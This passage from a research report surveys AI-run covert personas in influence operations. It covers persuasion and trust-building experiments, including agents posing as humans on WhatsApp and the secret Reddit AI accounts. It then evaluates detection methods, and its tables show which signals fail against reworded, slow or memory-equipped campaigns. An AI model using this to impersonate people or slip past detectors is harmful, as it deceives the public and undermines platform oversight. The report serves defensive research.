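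A covert persona faces much the same restriction. A persona posing as a retired nurse will not be convincing for long if it answers every message instantly with 300 polished words, and participants rated the slower model as more human-like. So a persona that has to seem human probably argues about as well as a coached debater, which would still be good value for an operator who pays only for software.

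The effects also faded. When 2,782 participants rated the issues again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. A persona that stays in touch might renew it every month, or people might tire of discussing politics with it.

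### Getting people to act

Peace Data's editors and Mia Ash wanted people to do something for them, and success at changing opinions poorly predicts success at changing behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), using 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with neutral ones.

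The conversations that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Factual argument about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still added about 16 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added about 21 points, as did asking for a small commitment before a larger one.

The effect on behaviour was also mainly among people who already supported the cause, much like Peace Data's success with Jack Delaney. A persona that has spent months learning what its contacts think would have a good idea of which ones to ask to act.

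The experiments against expert persuaders included a similar test with money. Participants who talked to a model gave Save the Children 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. About four and a half months later, when the researchers gave participants another £1, neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

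Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is a small commitment. Neither study asked anyone to let a stranger into a private group or pass on a document, and people may be far more careful about requests like that.

### Trust over days and weeks

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to comparing a persistent AI persona with a person doing the same job. It tested whether AI could carry out the trust-building stage of a romance scam. For seven days, participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed that both were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent with an invented life, for example as a freelance software engineer from Mumbai.

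Each morning the software gave the agent summaries of all the previous days' conversations, plus the last 20 messages. The software also split long replies into short messages, added typos and delays, and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The agent belongs at level 5 because what someone told it one day could shape what it wrote days later. But it ran for only a week, which is too short to meet the full definition of a persistent AI persona.

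By the end, participants trusted the agent more than the human partner on a score that combined three questionnaires (p = 0.007). They also sent it most of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive". On the last day, each partner asked participants to install a harmless app. 46% did so for the agent and 18% for the human.

Those percentages represent about ten people and four people, because only 22 of the 32 who enrolled finished the study. Depending on how many installed both apps, an exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, so the difference may be due to chance. The partners also recommended different apps, and some participants may have found the agent's productivity app more useful than the person's puzzle app.

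The higher trust scores are better evidence, but the human partners were a fairly weak comparison. They chatted as part of their regular jobs and, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, lacked the experience and desperation of real scammers. The study suggests that an agent can win more trust than briefly trained staff over a week when participants have agreed to talk to both every day. It offers little evidence on whether an agent could outdo the people behind Mia Ash over nine months.

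The UK AI Security Institute ran a longer and much larger study. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and a separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have experiences of their own and showed a friend's interest in the user.

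Participants found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points out of 100 at first, but by only 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment, however, grew over time. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warmer versions, even though people felt less understood as time went on. At the end of the month, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Attachment was strongest with moderate warmth, since the most effusive version put people off.

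These results suggest that an operator's contact might stay attached to a persona after the novelty wears off, and might tell it a good deal. Participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and higher with the warmer versions.

The results on memory give less support to the idea of a persistent AI persona. Kirk and colleagues gave some versions of the AI access to a participant's earlier conversations and withheld it from others. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but memory had little or no effect on most outcomes. However, they knew they were talking to software, and people may forgive software for forgetting things that a friend should remember. A covert persona presumably needs some memory to avoid detection, though people may tolerate lapses there too. Gressel's agent once forgot a participant's name, and the participants readily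 accepted excuses such as having a forgetful day.

### Does trust make later persuasion stronger?

No published experiment appears to have built a friendship first and then tested whether it made a political argument more convincing. The nearest equivalent is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers wanted to see how readily people would follow it in the fifth.

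The adviser's record mattered only when participants could check it. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real advantage for either. Trust tended to start high rather than build gradually, and it fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

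A persona that gives good advice about local planning rules for six months may earn its neighbours' trust, because they can see whether the advice was right. But contacts who can't check a political claim might have believed it from the start, in which case the six months of advice gained the operator nothing.

Being likeable may help an AI more than being right. Of the tactics Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was the most strongly associated with success. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier research in which warmth influenced trust in AI more than competence did. However, five short conversations about reasoning puzzles with an acknowledged AI are very different from a friendship, and people who trust an adviser on physics may not trust it on politics.

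In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each talked to one model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. The data could help show whether persuasion builds up or wears off over repeated conversations. But the researchers didn't vary how friendly the model was, and they told every model to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, which seems unlikely to build rapport.

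Kirk and colleagues had some participants discuss British policy with a warm or cold model for a month, but they measured attachment and wellbeing, not whether the model changed anyone's political views.

A direct test could have all participants chat with a persona about non-political topics for several weeks, then have either that persona or a new one make the same political argument. Any additional persuasion by the familiar persona would be the effect of the relationship. Adding personas run by trained people would show whether software is better than people at building that relationship. But the study would have to deceive participants for weeks about who was trying to influence them, and one earlier attempt at covert persuasion went badly.

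### The Reddit experiment

In April 2025, 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that a University of Zurich team had run AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts made more than a thousand comments, some under invented identities such as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The AI also tailored its arguments using people's Reddit histories, according to BGR.

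Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers used these awards to measure persuasion. VICE's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones in a draft of the results. iAfrica quotes the draft's claim that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments".

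The main ethical objection was that nobody in the forum had agreed to take part. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had finished. The researchers had also falsely told the models that users had consented and donated their data. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

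Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Its ethics committee had told the researchers that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but said its decisions weren't legally binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the researchers decided not to publish their results. The university promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before a study begins.

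In one respect this was the most realistic of the experiments, because real people met undisclosed AI accounts in a place where they were already arguing. But the evidence is weak. Outsiders can't check the analysis without a published paper. Ordinary commenters also vary greatly in effort, so a model that writes a full, tailored argument every time could easily beat the average commenter without matching a good one.

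People also come to r/changemyview prepared to change their minds, and the forum rewards them for saying they have, so it probably produces more changes of mind than a football page would. A delta records what someone said at the time, which may not be what they believed a month later. The reported figures don't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of claiming to be, say, a survivor of sexual assault. A person can award a delta after a single good comment, so the results don't show that the accounts built any relationships.

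### From an experiment to an operation

Participants in these studies were paid for their attention, which is probably the biggest difference from a real operation. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so they don't seem to have been merely tolerating the conversation. They had, however, chosen to join a study. This problem of self-selection comes up in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript behind the three-country study of voters, along with the distractions of a real campaign.

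The researchers also recruited the voters, and their software matched each one with a model on arrival. An operator, by contrast, has to keep accounts active, find people whose votes might change, and get them to answer a stranger.

Disclosing that a writer is an AI may matter less. Participants in the voting study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and might have been more receptive to someone they took for a fellow voter. But the models also did well against debaters when participants had no information about who was writing. Hackenburg and colleagues add that earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated reduces its effect.

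Opposing messages could cancel much of the effect. The control groups in these experiments generally talked about something neutral or had no persuasive conversation, so nobody argued the other side. During an election, a voter who hears from a persona may also hear from a relative, a newspaper and the opposing party within days. This may partly explain why field experiments on campaign contact find so little effect on votes, while a six-minute chat in a survey can produce an effect of several points.

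### How many votes would change?

The example below turns the American result into an expected number of votes. In it, 1,000 personas each message 50 voters, or 50,000 in all, none of whom supports the operator's candidate at the start. The voters are strangers in the first version and contacts the personas have already made in the second.

Three of the rates are invented: 5% of strangers reply, half of existing contacts are willing to discuss the election, and 65% of people vote. The other rates come from the experiments. Of the 2,644 people who registered for Talk2AI, 814 (31%) completed all four weekly conversations, so the example assumes that 31% of the strangers who reply are still talking in the fourth week, when the persona brings up the election.

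| Step | Strangers | Existing contacts |
|---|---|---|
| People the personas message | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Willing to talk | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Still talking when the election comes up | 770 | 25,000 |
| Switch to the candidate (1 in 25) | 31 | 1,000 |
| Still support the candidate a month later (one-third) | 10 | 333 |
| Vote (65%) | 7 | 217 |

If all 50,000 people had the conversation and then voted immediately, the same 1-in-25 rate would produce 2,000 changed votes. Accounting for contact rates, dropout, fading persuasion and voter turnout reduces that to 7 for strangers. With the 1-in-10 rate from Canada and Poland, the totals would be about 17 and 542.

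In this example, existing contacts produce about 30 times as many votes as strangers, entirely because more of them are willing to have the conversation. The example assumes that friendship makes the argument no more persuasive. This supports the view that conversation can work as a form of distribution, but only if real contacts are roughly ten times as willing to talk, which none of these experiments measured.

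Several of the assumptions favor the operator. Judging by the slowed-down model, a persona that writes at human speed would keep only about 70% of the effect, which would reduce the 217 votes to about 150. The example also has no opposing voices, and a persona's friends may mostly agree with it already, which leaves fewer people to convert. On the other hand, an operator who raised the election in the final week would lose fewer votes because the effect would have less time to fade. Each person who switches from the main rival also changes the margin by two votes.

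The patient approach looks like an expensive way to win votes. Based on the figures in the earlier cost model, creating 1,000 software personas and running them for six months would cost $170,000, ignoring any that platforms remove. That is $170 for each of the 1,000 people who switch, before any of the persuasion fades. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate from two survey experiments that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, though traditional methods currently scale better.

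An operator with $170,000 to spend on influencing a national election would therefore probably do better to buy adverts. But 217 votes would be more than enough to change the result of a mayoral race decided by 100 votes.

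## Tests of detection methods

The personas in the last example are worth their cost only if they stay online long enough to make friends, which depends on whether detectors catch them. Some detectors estimate whether software wrote a text, and others estimate whether an account is fake. Even a perfect detector of AI text would flag a pensioner's letter to the council because a model polished it, though she isn't deceiving anyone, and it would miss a troll-farm employee who types every word.

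Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake item above a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Human judgement

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that people's accuracy at recognising AI-made content was mostly close to chance. In one of the studies, 565 American students and adults judged whether social media accounts were bots and did no better than guessing.

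Suspicion may greatly improve detection. In another study in the review, participants chatted with a partner that might be a person or an AI. They correctly identified the partner 85% of the time when researchers had warned them about the AI, and 52% of the time when they had not been warned. Only 21 women took part, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. People contacted by a covert persona are like the participants who got no warning.

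Groups can do better than individuals at detecting bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots and 225 human accounts, though only 86 of the people were active. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding an automatic detector. Each day, participants reported accounts they suspected of being bots.

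Bots made up 47% of the accounts reported by only one participant and six of the seven accounts with four reports. But nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots, and participants did not improve over the five days, perhaps because they never learned whether their reports were right.

*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), which studies a Reddit forum where members examine suspicious media together, also suggests that groups can detect AI-generated media that individuals miss, at least for now. This kind of check requires several people to see the same material, but in a private conversation only one person sees it, and that person probably likes the persona.

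### Classifiers of AI-written text

A text classifier learns from examples that researchers have labelled as human or AI. Other detectors need no special training and measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Researchers can also ask a leading model who wrote a text.

Detectors now work very well on long English texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested them on 36,427 documents from a collection whose texts average 751 words. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

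Detection was less reliable when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose, which is how the Kenyan operator worked. On a smaller sample, the best models classified the prose as AI-written in 77% to 81% of these cases, some of which had only light edits.

Detection also depends on the language of the text. In a test described in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an earlier version of Pangram caught 71% of AI texts in languages other than English, and an open detector caught 36%. These tools may therefore be much less likely to detect an operation in Swahili or Burmese than one in English.

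Short posts are harder to classify because they contain few clues. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that Pangram performs best on complete sentences totalling more than 100 words, and the paper presents its estimates for X posts with caution.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models write messages in the style of real Reddit and Telegram users, in 17 languages, and trained classifiers on these imitations. The best classifier scored an AUC of 0.97 on new messages of the same kind, but none scored above 0.72 on single posts by real bots.

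Those real bots came from the 2023 "fox8" botnet study, which identified AI-run Twitter accounts from posts that gave them away. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that such bots were relatively easy to spot and predate today's models, so a high score on them doesn't show that a detector would catch a careful operator now.

Still, the fox8 results show how much it helps to judge an account by all its posts. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each account's posts, their best AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.99. With just 20 posts per account, it was about 0.97. Averaging helps because a single post may look human by chance, and such errors tend to cancel out over many posts.

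An operator who spends six months building trust in a persona in public also gives the platform six months of text to analyse. The platform's advantage shrinks if the persona writes mostly in private.

Memory makes detection somewhat harder. When the imitating model could read the user's earlier conversations, the best classifier's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.95, and the AUC of a classifier trained on other data fell from 0.75 to 0.66. The larger of the two imitating models was also harder to detect, and operators can now use much better models than either.

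### Classifiers of whole accounts

Account-level bot classifiers look at an account's text along with features such as how often it posts, how quickly it gains followers and whom it follows, then compare these with those of accounts already labelled as bots or people. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang and Lin, 2026) argues that accounts run by language models undermine this approach because they can keep changing how they write and behave, whereas older classifiers assume fairly stable patterns.

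La Gatta and colleagues tested existing classifiers, without retraining them, on the bots in their experiment. One, BotBuster, caught 60% of the bots, and 56% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Another labelled every account a bot and was right 51% of the time, so about half the accounts in this comparison were bots. BotBuster must therefore have wrongly flagged about half of the real users. On a real platform, where fakes are much rarer, BotBuster would be useless on its own.

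Retraining the classifiers on accounts from the experiment improved detection considerably, but a platform can do this only after identifying part of a campaign. Combining human reports with the classifiers also worked better than using either alone. People and classifiers agreed on which accounts were bots barely more often than chance, so each could catch some that the other missed.

### Graphs of coordination

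Researchers use coordination graphs to find accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that they first connect each account to its actions, such as sharing a particular link, and then connect accounts to each other according to how much their actions overlap. The method assumes that real users usually behave somewhat distinctively.

Researchers often give rare items more weight when comparing accounts, because two accounts that repeatedly share the same obscure page are more suspicious than two that share the day's biggest news story. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared accounts by their retweets, hashtags, links, vocabulary and images, kept only the top 0.001% of similarity scores, and examined the resulting groups by hand.

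The best recent test of these methods against AI-written campaigns comes from *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026). The researchers inserted fictional campaigns into real data from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5 to 20 fake channels, which mostly published ordinary posts imitating a real channel's voice and added either one or four campaign messages a day. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels were fake.

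| Signal | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts (AUC 1.00) | Reworded posts (0.36–0.53) |
| Same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link (1.00) | Posts without one (no useful signal) |
| Posting at the same times | Posts within five minutes of each other (0.95–0.97) | Posts spread over six hours (0.42–0.54) |
| Similar words | Reworded posts that named the same invented groups (0.86–0.93) | Campaigns of five channels (0.63) |
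| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel a day (1.00) | One vague campaign post a day (0.87–0.94, but see below) |

The older signals disappear as soon as each persona writes its own version at its own time. Similarity of meaning is then a much more reliable signal. Detection methods that use it convert each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so they can match two posts with no words in common. This approach even detected campaigns in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

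The method stopped being useful when the campaign slowed down. Although its AUC was 0.87, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious was fake. Real channels that relay the same news agencies resembled each other even more than the fake ones did. The signal would probably be weaker still for a persona that spends most of its time on friendship and mentions politics once a week.

The mistakes also fell unevenly across political groups. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the channels in a slow campaign, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the June 2025 war, the detector based on similar words instead flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels, although there were only eight. A platform that automatically acted on either detector's flags would silence some political communities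 much more than others.

### Signals outside the text

Platforms can also check which devices an account uses, where it logs in from, which email address or phone number it registered with, and who pays for its adverts. If 40 supposedly unrelated accounts share one phone, the phone links them even if they all write differently. These signals are therefore among the most likely to keep working when personas have distinct voices and good memories.

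X's location data contradicted the biography of the fake journalist "Ervin B. Hoskins". A shared internet connection can also suggest that the same operator runs several accounts, but families and internet café customers share connections too. Operators can disguise their location or buy accounts that real people created. Outsiders can't measure how often these checks fail, because only the companies have the data.

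AI developers can also look for operations in how accounts use their models, regardless of how the published posts look. OpenAI says its monitoring focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions with the model. This makes sense because a request for one comment about electricity bills is harmless. But in the "Data Center Bandwagon" case, the same accounts also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, according to OpenAI's June 2026 report. Together, the requests look much more like an operation.

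This kind of monitoring may reveal more as operators automate more, because an agent has to receive its identity, instructions and memories in some form. It can't cover open-weight models that operators run themselves, or stages of an operation that use another company's model, a possibility OpenAI has warned about. Developers don't publish how many operations they miss, so outsiders can't calculate a detection rate.

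A persona's memory could help researchers detect it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* proposes that researchers track how consistent a persona stays, whom it interacts with and how it responds to correction. Real people forget things, change jobs and lose touch with friends, so a persona that never does might stand out. This is still a research agenda, and an operator could easily tell a model to be forgetful.

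### Simulated operators

Researchers can't easily watch a hostile network coordinate, so some simulate one. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) placed 10 operator agents among 40 agents representing ordinary users. The operators had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. In one version they knew only the goal, in a second they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to agree on a strategy.

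When the operators knew who their teammates were, the share of their reposts that were of one another's posts rose from 82% to 96%. It was 94% when they also held meetings. No person told them how to coordinate.

The operator agents' posts were very similar even without teammates. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, pairs of their posts averaged 0.89 when the agents knew only the goal, compared with 0.62 for ordinary users. When the agents held meetings, the average rose only to 0.91. Most of the similarity therefore seems to have come from giving the same model the same task, not from coordination. This similarity helps detect operators who don't vary the model or the task, but real volunteers with the same talking points might also write similar posts.

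The simulation also made detection easier than it might be in practice. The operators' task rewarded visibility, and they repeatedly recommended unified messages and shared phrases in their meetings, which a coordination graph can detect. The bots in La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had lost points in training whenever a detector suspended them. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that they used one model, one hashtag and only three runs of each version.

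When Antonakaki and Ioannidis moved their campaigns into a fully simulated version of Telegram, the meaning-based detector's score against one type of campaign fell from 1.00 in real data to about 0.6. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times more similar to one another than the real ones, so the entire population looked like a coordinated campaign. The fake channels also published more ordinary posts in the simulation, which diluted the signal, but the researchers think this mattered much less.

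Detection scores from artificial populations may therefore be far too high or far too low. The result could also be an early warning, because real discussions may start to look more like the simulation if millions of people let similar models write their posts.

Olejnik and colleagues argue from their much larger simulation that checking content isn't enough, because a campaign's accounts can look dispersed even when the campaign as a whole is coordinated. That is plausible, but none of these simulations includes months of private friendship with a real person, or the device and login records a platform would have. The simulated Telegram channels had no memory beyond examples of their style and the last six hours of posts.

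### Why a good detector can still be mostly wrong

Fake accounts are rare compared with real ones, so even a small error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of real users. It would flag 4,500 fakes and 19,900 real people, so only about 18% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

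The platform could act only when a coordination signal also flags the account. Suppose this second signal catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 0.5% of real users. If the two signals make mistakes independently, both flag 3,600 fakes and about 100 real users, so 97% of those accounts are fake. However, 1,400 fakes escape, compared with 500 using the first signal alone.

| Method | Fakes flagged | Real users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
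|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| Both signals, independent errors | 3,600 | about 100 | 97% |
| Both signals, overlapping errors | 3,600 | 1,990 | 64% |
| Both signals, slow campaign | 3,600 | about 3,300 | 52% |

Treating the errors of different detection methods as independent is a strong assumption. If volunteers for a hospital campaign all adapt the same AI-written template on the same evening, a text detector may flag them for the writing and a coordination graph for the similarity, although they have done nothing wrong. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) stresses that people can act alike without manipulation.

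The third row assumes that the second detector also flags 10% of the real users flagged by the first, or 1,990 people. The second detector could still have an error rate of 0.5% across the whole platform, because those 1,990 people would be only 40% of the 4,975 real users it flags. Testing each detector separately would not reveal this overlap.

In the last row, the errors are still independent, but the false-positive rate is 16.6%, the average that Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured for the slow campaign. They measured it on Telegram channels, so it may not apply to personal accounts, but it shows how much the results depend on the kind of campaign.

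Detectors can also mistake accounts that a campaign has persuaded for accounts that belong to it. In the simulated Telegram, some ordinary channels began repeating the campaign's claims, and detectors then flagged many of them as part of it. A platform that removed such accounts would punish the people the operation had deceived.

The two signals may also miss some of the same fakes, such as personas with a distinct voice and no visible partners. If 50 of the 5,000 fakes were like this, missing all of them would lower the platform's overall detection rate by only one percentage point. Under the earlier cost model, these could be the personas that matter most.

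### Three proposed defences

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor traffic continuously for agreement that is statistically unlikely to be a coincidence, with public audits of the results. The advantage is that nobody has to decide which opinions are true. Monitoring should work reasonably well against personas that push one message loudly.

The main harm from detection would be to legitimate campaigners. Unions, charities and protest movements often ask people to post the same thing at the same time, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that genuine grassroots activity is hard to distinguish from malicious coordination. Continuous monitoring also means keeping records of who agrees with whom, which a government could misuse. At a minimum, people who are flagged should get a human review and a chance to appeal, and auditors should publish error rates for different political communities.

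A trusted issuer gives someone a proof-of-personhood credential after checking that they are a real person who doesn't already have one. With suitable cryptography, they can prove to a platform that they hold a credential without revealing their name, and the platform can limit each person to one account.

Requiring each account to have a credential showing that a real person holds it would be a serious obstacle to an operator who wants 10,000 accounts. It would do less against one who needs 20 good accounts, since 20 employees could use their own credentials and have a model write their messages. The credentials wouldn't show who wrote the messages. Governments that run influence operations might also be able to issue credentials to their own staff.

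Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity signals among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder, but they acknowledge serious drawbacks. Millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if their real names leak. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting verified people post anonymously, with periodic checks and perhaps a symbolic fee. A fee of a dollar a month would hardly deter an operator who already spends $20 on each persona, though it could exclude some poor users.

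Hiding someone's name may not protect them for long. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, working from a single comment each time. Its answers about public texts were right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25%. Anyone who has written a lot online could be recognisable from their style, whatever credential they use.

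Labelling AI content is the least promising of the three for this problem. A law that relies on people to declare their use of AI would miss covert operators, because only honest campaigners will comply. The subtitle of *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* indicates that many legitimate campaigns already use AI without disclosing it, so a detector-based label would mark their material alongside propaganda. It would also mark the writing of people who use a model because they write poorly in the local language.

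Schroeder and colleagues propose a more targeted version, optional "AI shields" that label posts from likely swarms and let users hide them. The shields at least aim to detect coordination rather than AI use. The software could calculate the scores on the user's device to protect privacy. But if the scores were no more accurate than the first detector in the example, more than four in five labelled accounts would belong to real people. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that a swarm could file false reports to get its opponents labelled.

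### Private messages

Nearly all of these tests use public posts, but personas are most likely to build relationships in private messages, which outsiders observe least. On services with end-to-end encryption, even the platform can't read messages, and weakening the encryption to find a small number of fakes would expose everyone's conversations.

Platforms can still use some information without reading messages, such as how many strangers an account contacts and how many reply. Accounts that contact many strangers should stand out, but a persona that starts two conversations a month would look like an ordinary user. Operators can also move a contact from one company's service to another, as Mia Ash's operators did, so that no single company sees the whole relationship.

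User reports are the obvious alternative, but they depend on someone suspecting a false identity, which Peace Data's freelancers apparently never did.

The best opportunity to detect a scam may come before the private conversation starts. One scam network described by OpenAI approached a stranger by replying publicly to their Facebook post about golf. A platform can examine replies like that without opening anyone's messages, and can warn the recipient if the account has approached many other people the same way. Judging by the small chat study in Ramos's review, even a simple warning that a new friend might be an AI could make people much better at noticing when it is.

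## How investigators establish who is behind a network

Detecting a coordinated network may not reveal who is behind it. Suppose forty accounts attack plans for a dam in similar words. Login records showing that one phone registered them all would establish that the accounts are linked. If the phone belongs to an employee of an advertising agency who ran the accounts at work, investigators have found the operator. An invoice from the agency to a rival power company would identify the client. To show that a state directed the campaign, investigators would need other evidence, such as messages in which an official told the power company what to do.

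People often treat these four findings as one, especially once someone has named a country. "Chinese-origin" usually means only that the operators seem to work from China, whether for a ministry, a contractor or themselves. Whoever benefits from a campaign isn't necessarily the client. Anthropic traced the false news operation in Bangladesh to one person in Gaibandha District, who favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. It found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

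Uncertainty accumulates when each finding depends on the ones before it. In an invented example, investigators are 90% sure that a set of accounts is linked. Assuming the earlier findings are right at each step, they are 80% sure who operated the accounts, 70% sure who paid the operator, and 60% sure that a state directed the client. The chance that all four findings are right is only about 30%. A single confidence level for the whole case would not show that the first finding is very likely right but the full account is probably wrong.

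### Technical, behavioural and contextual evidence

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (James Pamment and Victoria Smith, 2022) sorts the evidence into three types. Technical evidence consists of traces in machines and online services, such as domain registrations, internet addresses and the shared Analytics account that connected the "Raphael Badani" websites. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, including when they post and which tactics they reuse. Contextual evidence covers what the material argues, whom it helps and the political situation at the time. Pamment and Smith also ask investigators to consider the legal and ethical consequences of naming someone.

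Each type of evidence can mislead. Two unrelated websites may rent space from the same host, a rival can copy a tactic, and several governments may want the same politician to lose. An attribution is therefore much stronger when it combines types that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

Pamment and Smith distinguish open sources, which anyone can examine, from companies' private data and classified intelligence. The strongest technical evidence is often private or classified, so the people best able to identify an operator are often limited in what evidence they can publish.

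France's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, VIGINUM, groups activity by method before anyone assigns blame. *Guerre en Ukraine*, a report from VIGINUM's parent body, the SGDSN, calls these groupings *modes opératoires informationnels*, or information operating methods. The tactics it lists for Russian actors include running social media accounts for invented people and creating false news sites. Grouping lets investigators track a campaign for years without knowing who employs its staff. It also separates VIGINUM's technical findings from the French government's political decision to accuse another state.

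The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, proposed a scale for classifying channels by their connection to a state in its March 2025 threat report. The scale starts with a state's official channels, followed by outlets it openly controls. "State-linked" channels hide their connection, but investigators have evidence of it. "State-aligned" channels behave in ways that fit a state's campaigns, but investigators can't prove a connection. This last category lets investigators describe a suspicious website accurately without accusing its owner of working for a foreign government.

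Many investigators also borrow confidence levels from intelligence agencies. High confidence generally means that good information from several sources supports a judgement, though the judgement can still be wrong. Low confidence means that the information is thin or open to other explanations. One case can contain judgements at both levels. Anthropic describes the attempt to recruit informants in Syria as aligned with the Chinese government, but has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor and not a state security officer. The operator had drafted bids and brochures for government clients, as a contractor would, but that doesn't settle who employed them.

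### A French agency with unknown clients

Anthropic's investigation of the French advertising agency, which it labels GTG-54002, supports the first two findings but not the other two. The evidence that the roughly 70 false news sites belonged together is strong. Their domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and the sites shared a single deployment (one installation on a hosting service), whose identifier tied them to one operator account.

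Shared hosting alone would have been weak evidence, because a large host may serve thousands of unrelated customers. A single deployment is much stronger evidence, because a stranger could not normally publish through it. The operators' behaviour also suggested common control. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Most of the more than 250 X accounts that commented on the network's material were created in June and July 2025, when the sites were being set up.

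Anthropic then names LKM Company as the operator but doesn't explain how it linked the account to the company. Payment details or a work email address could have connected them. Anthropic doesn't include a reply from LKM.

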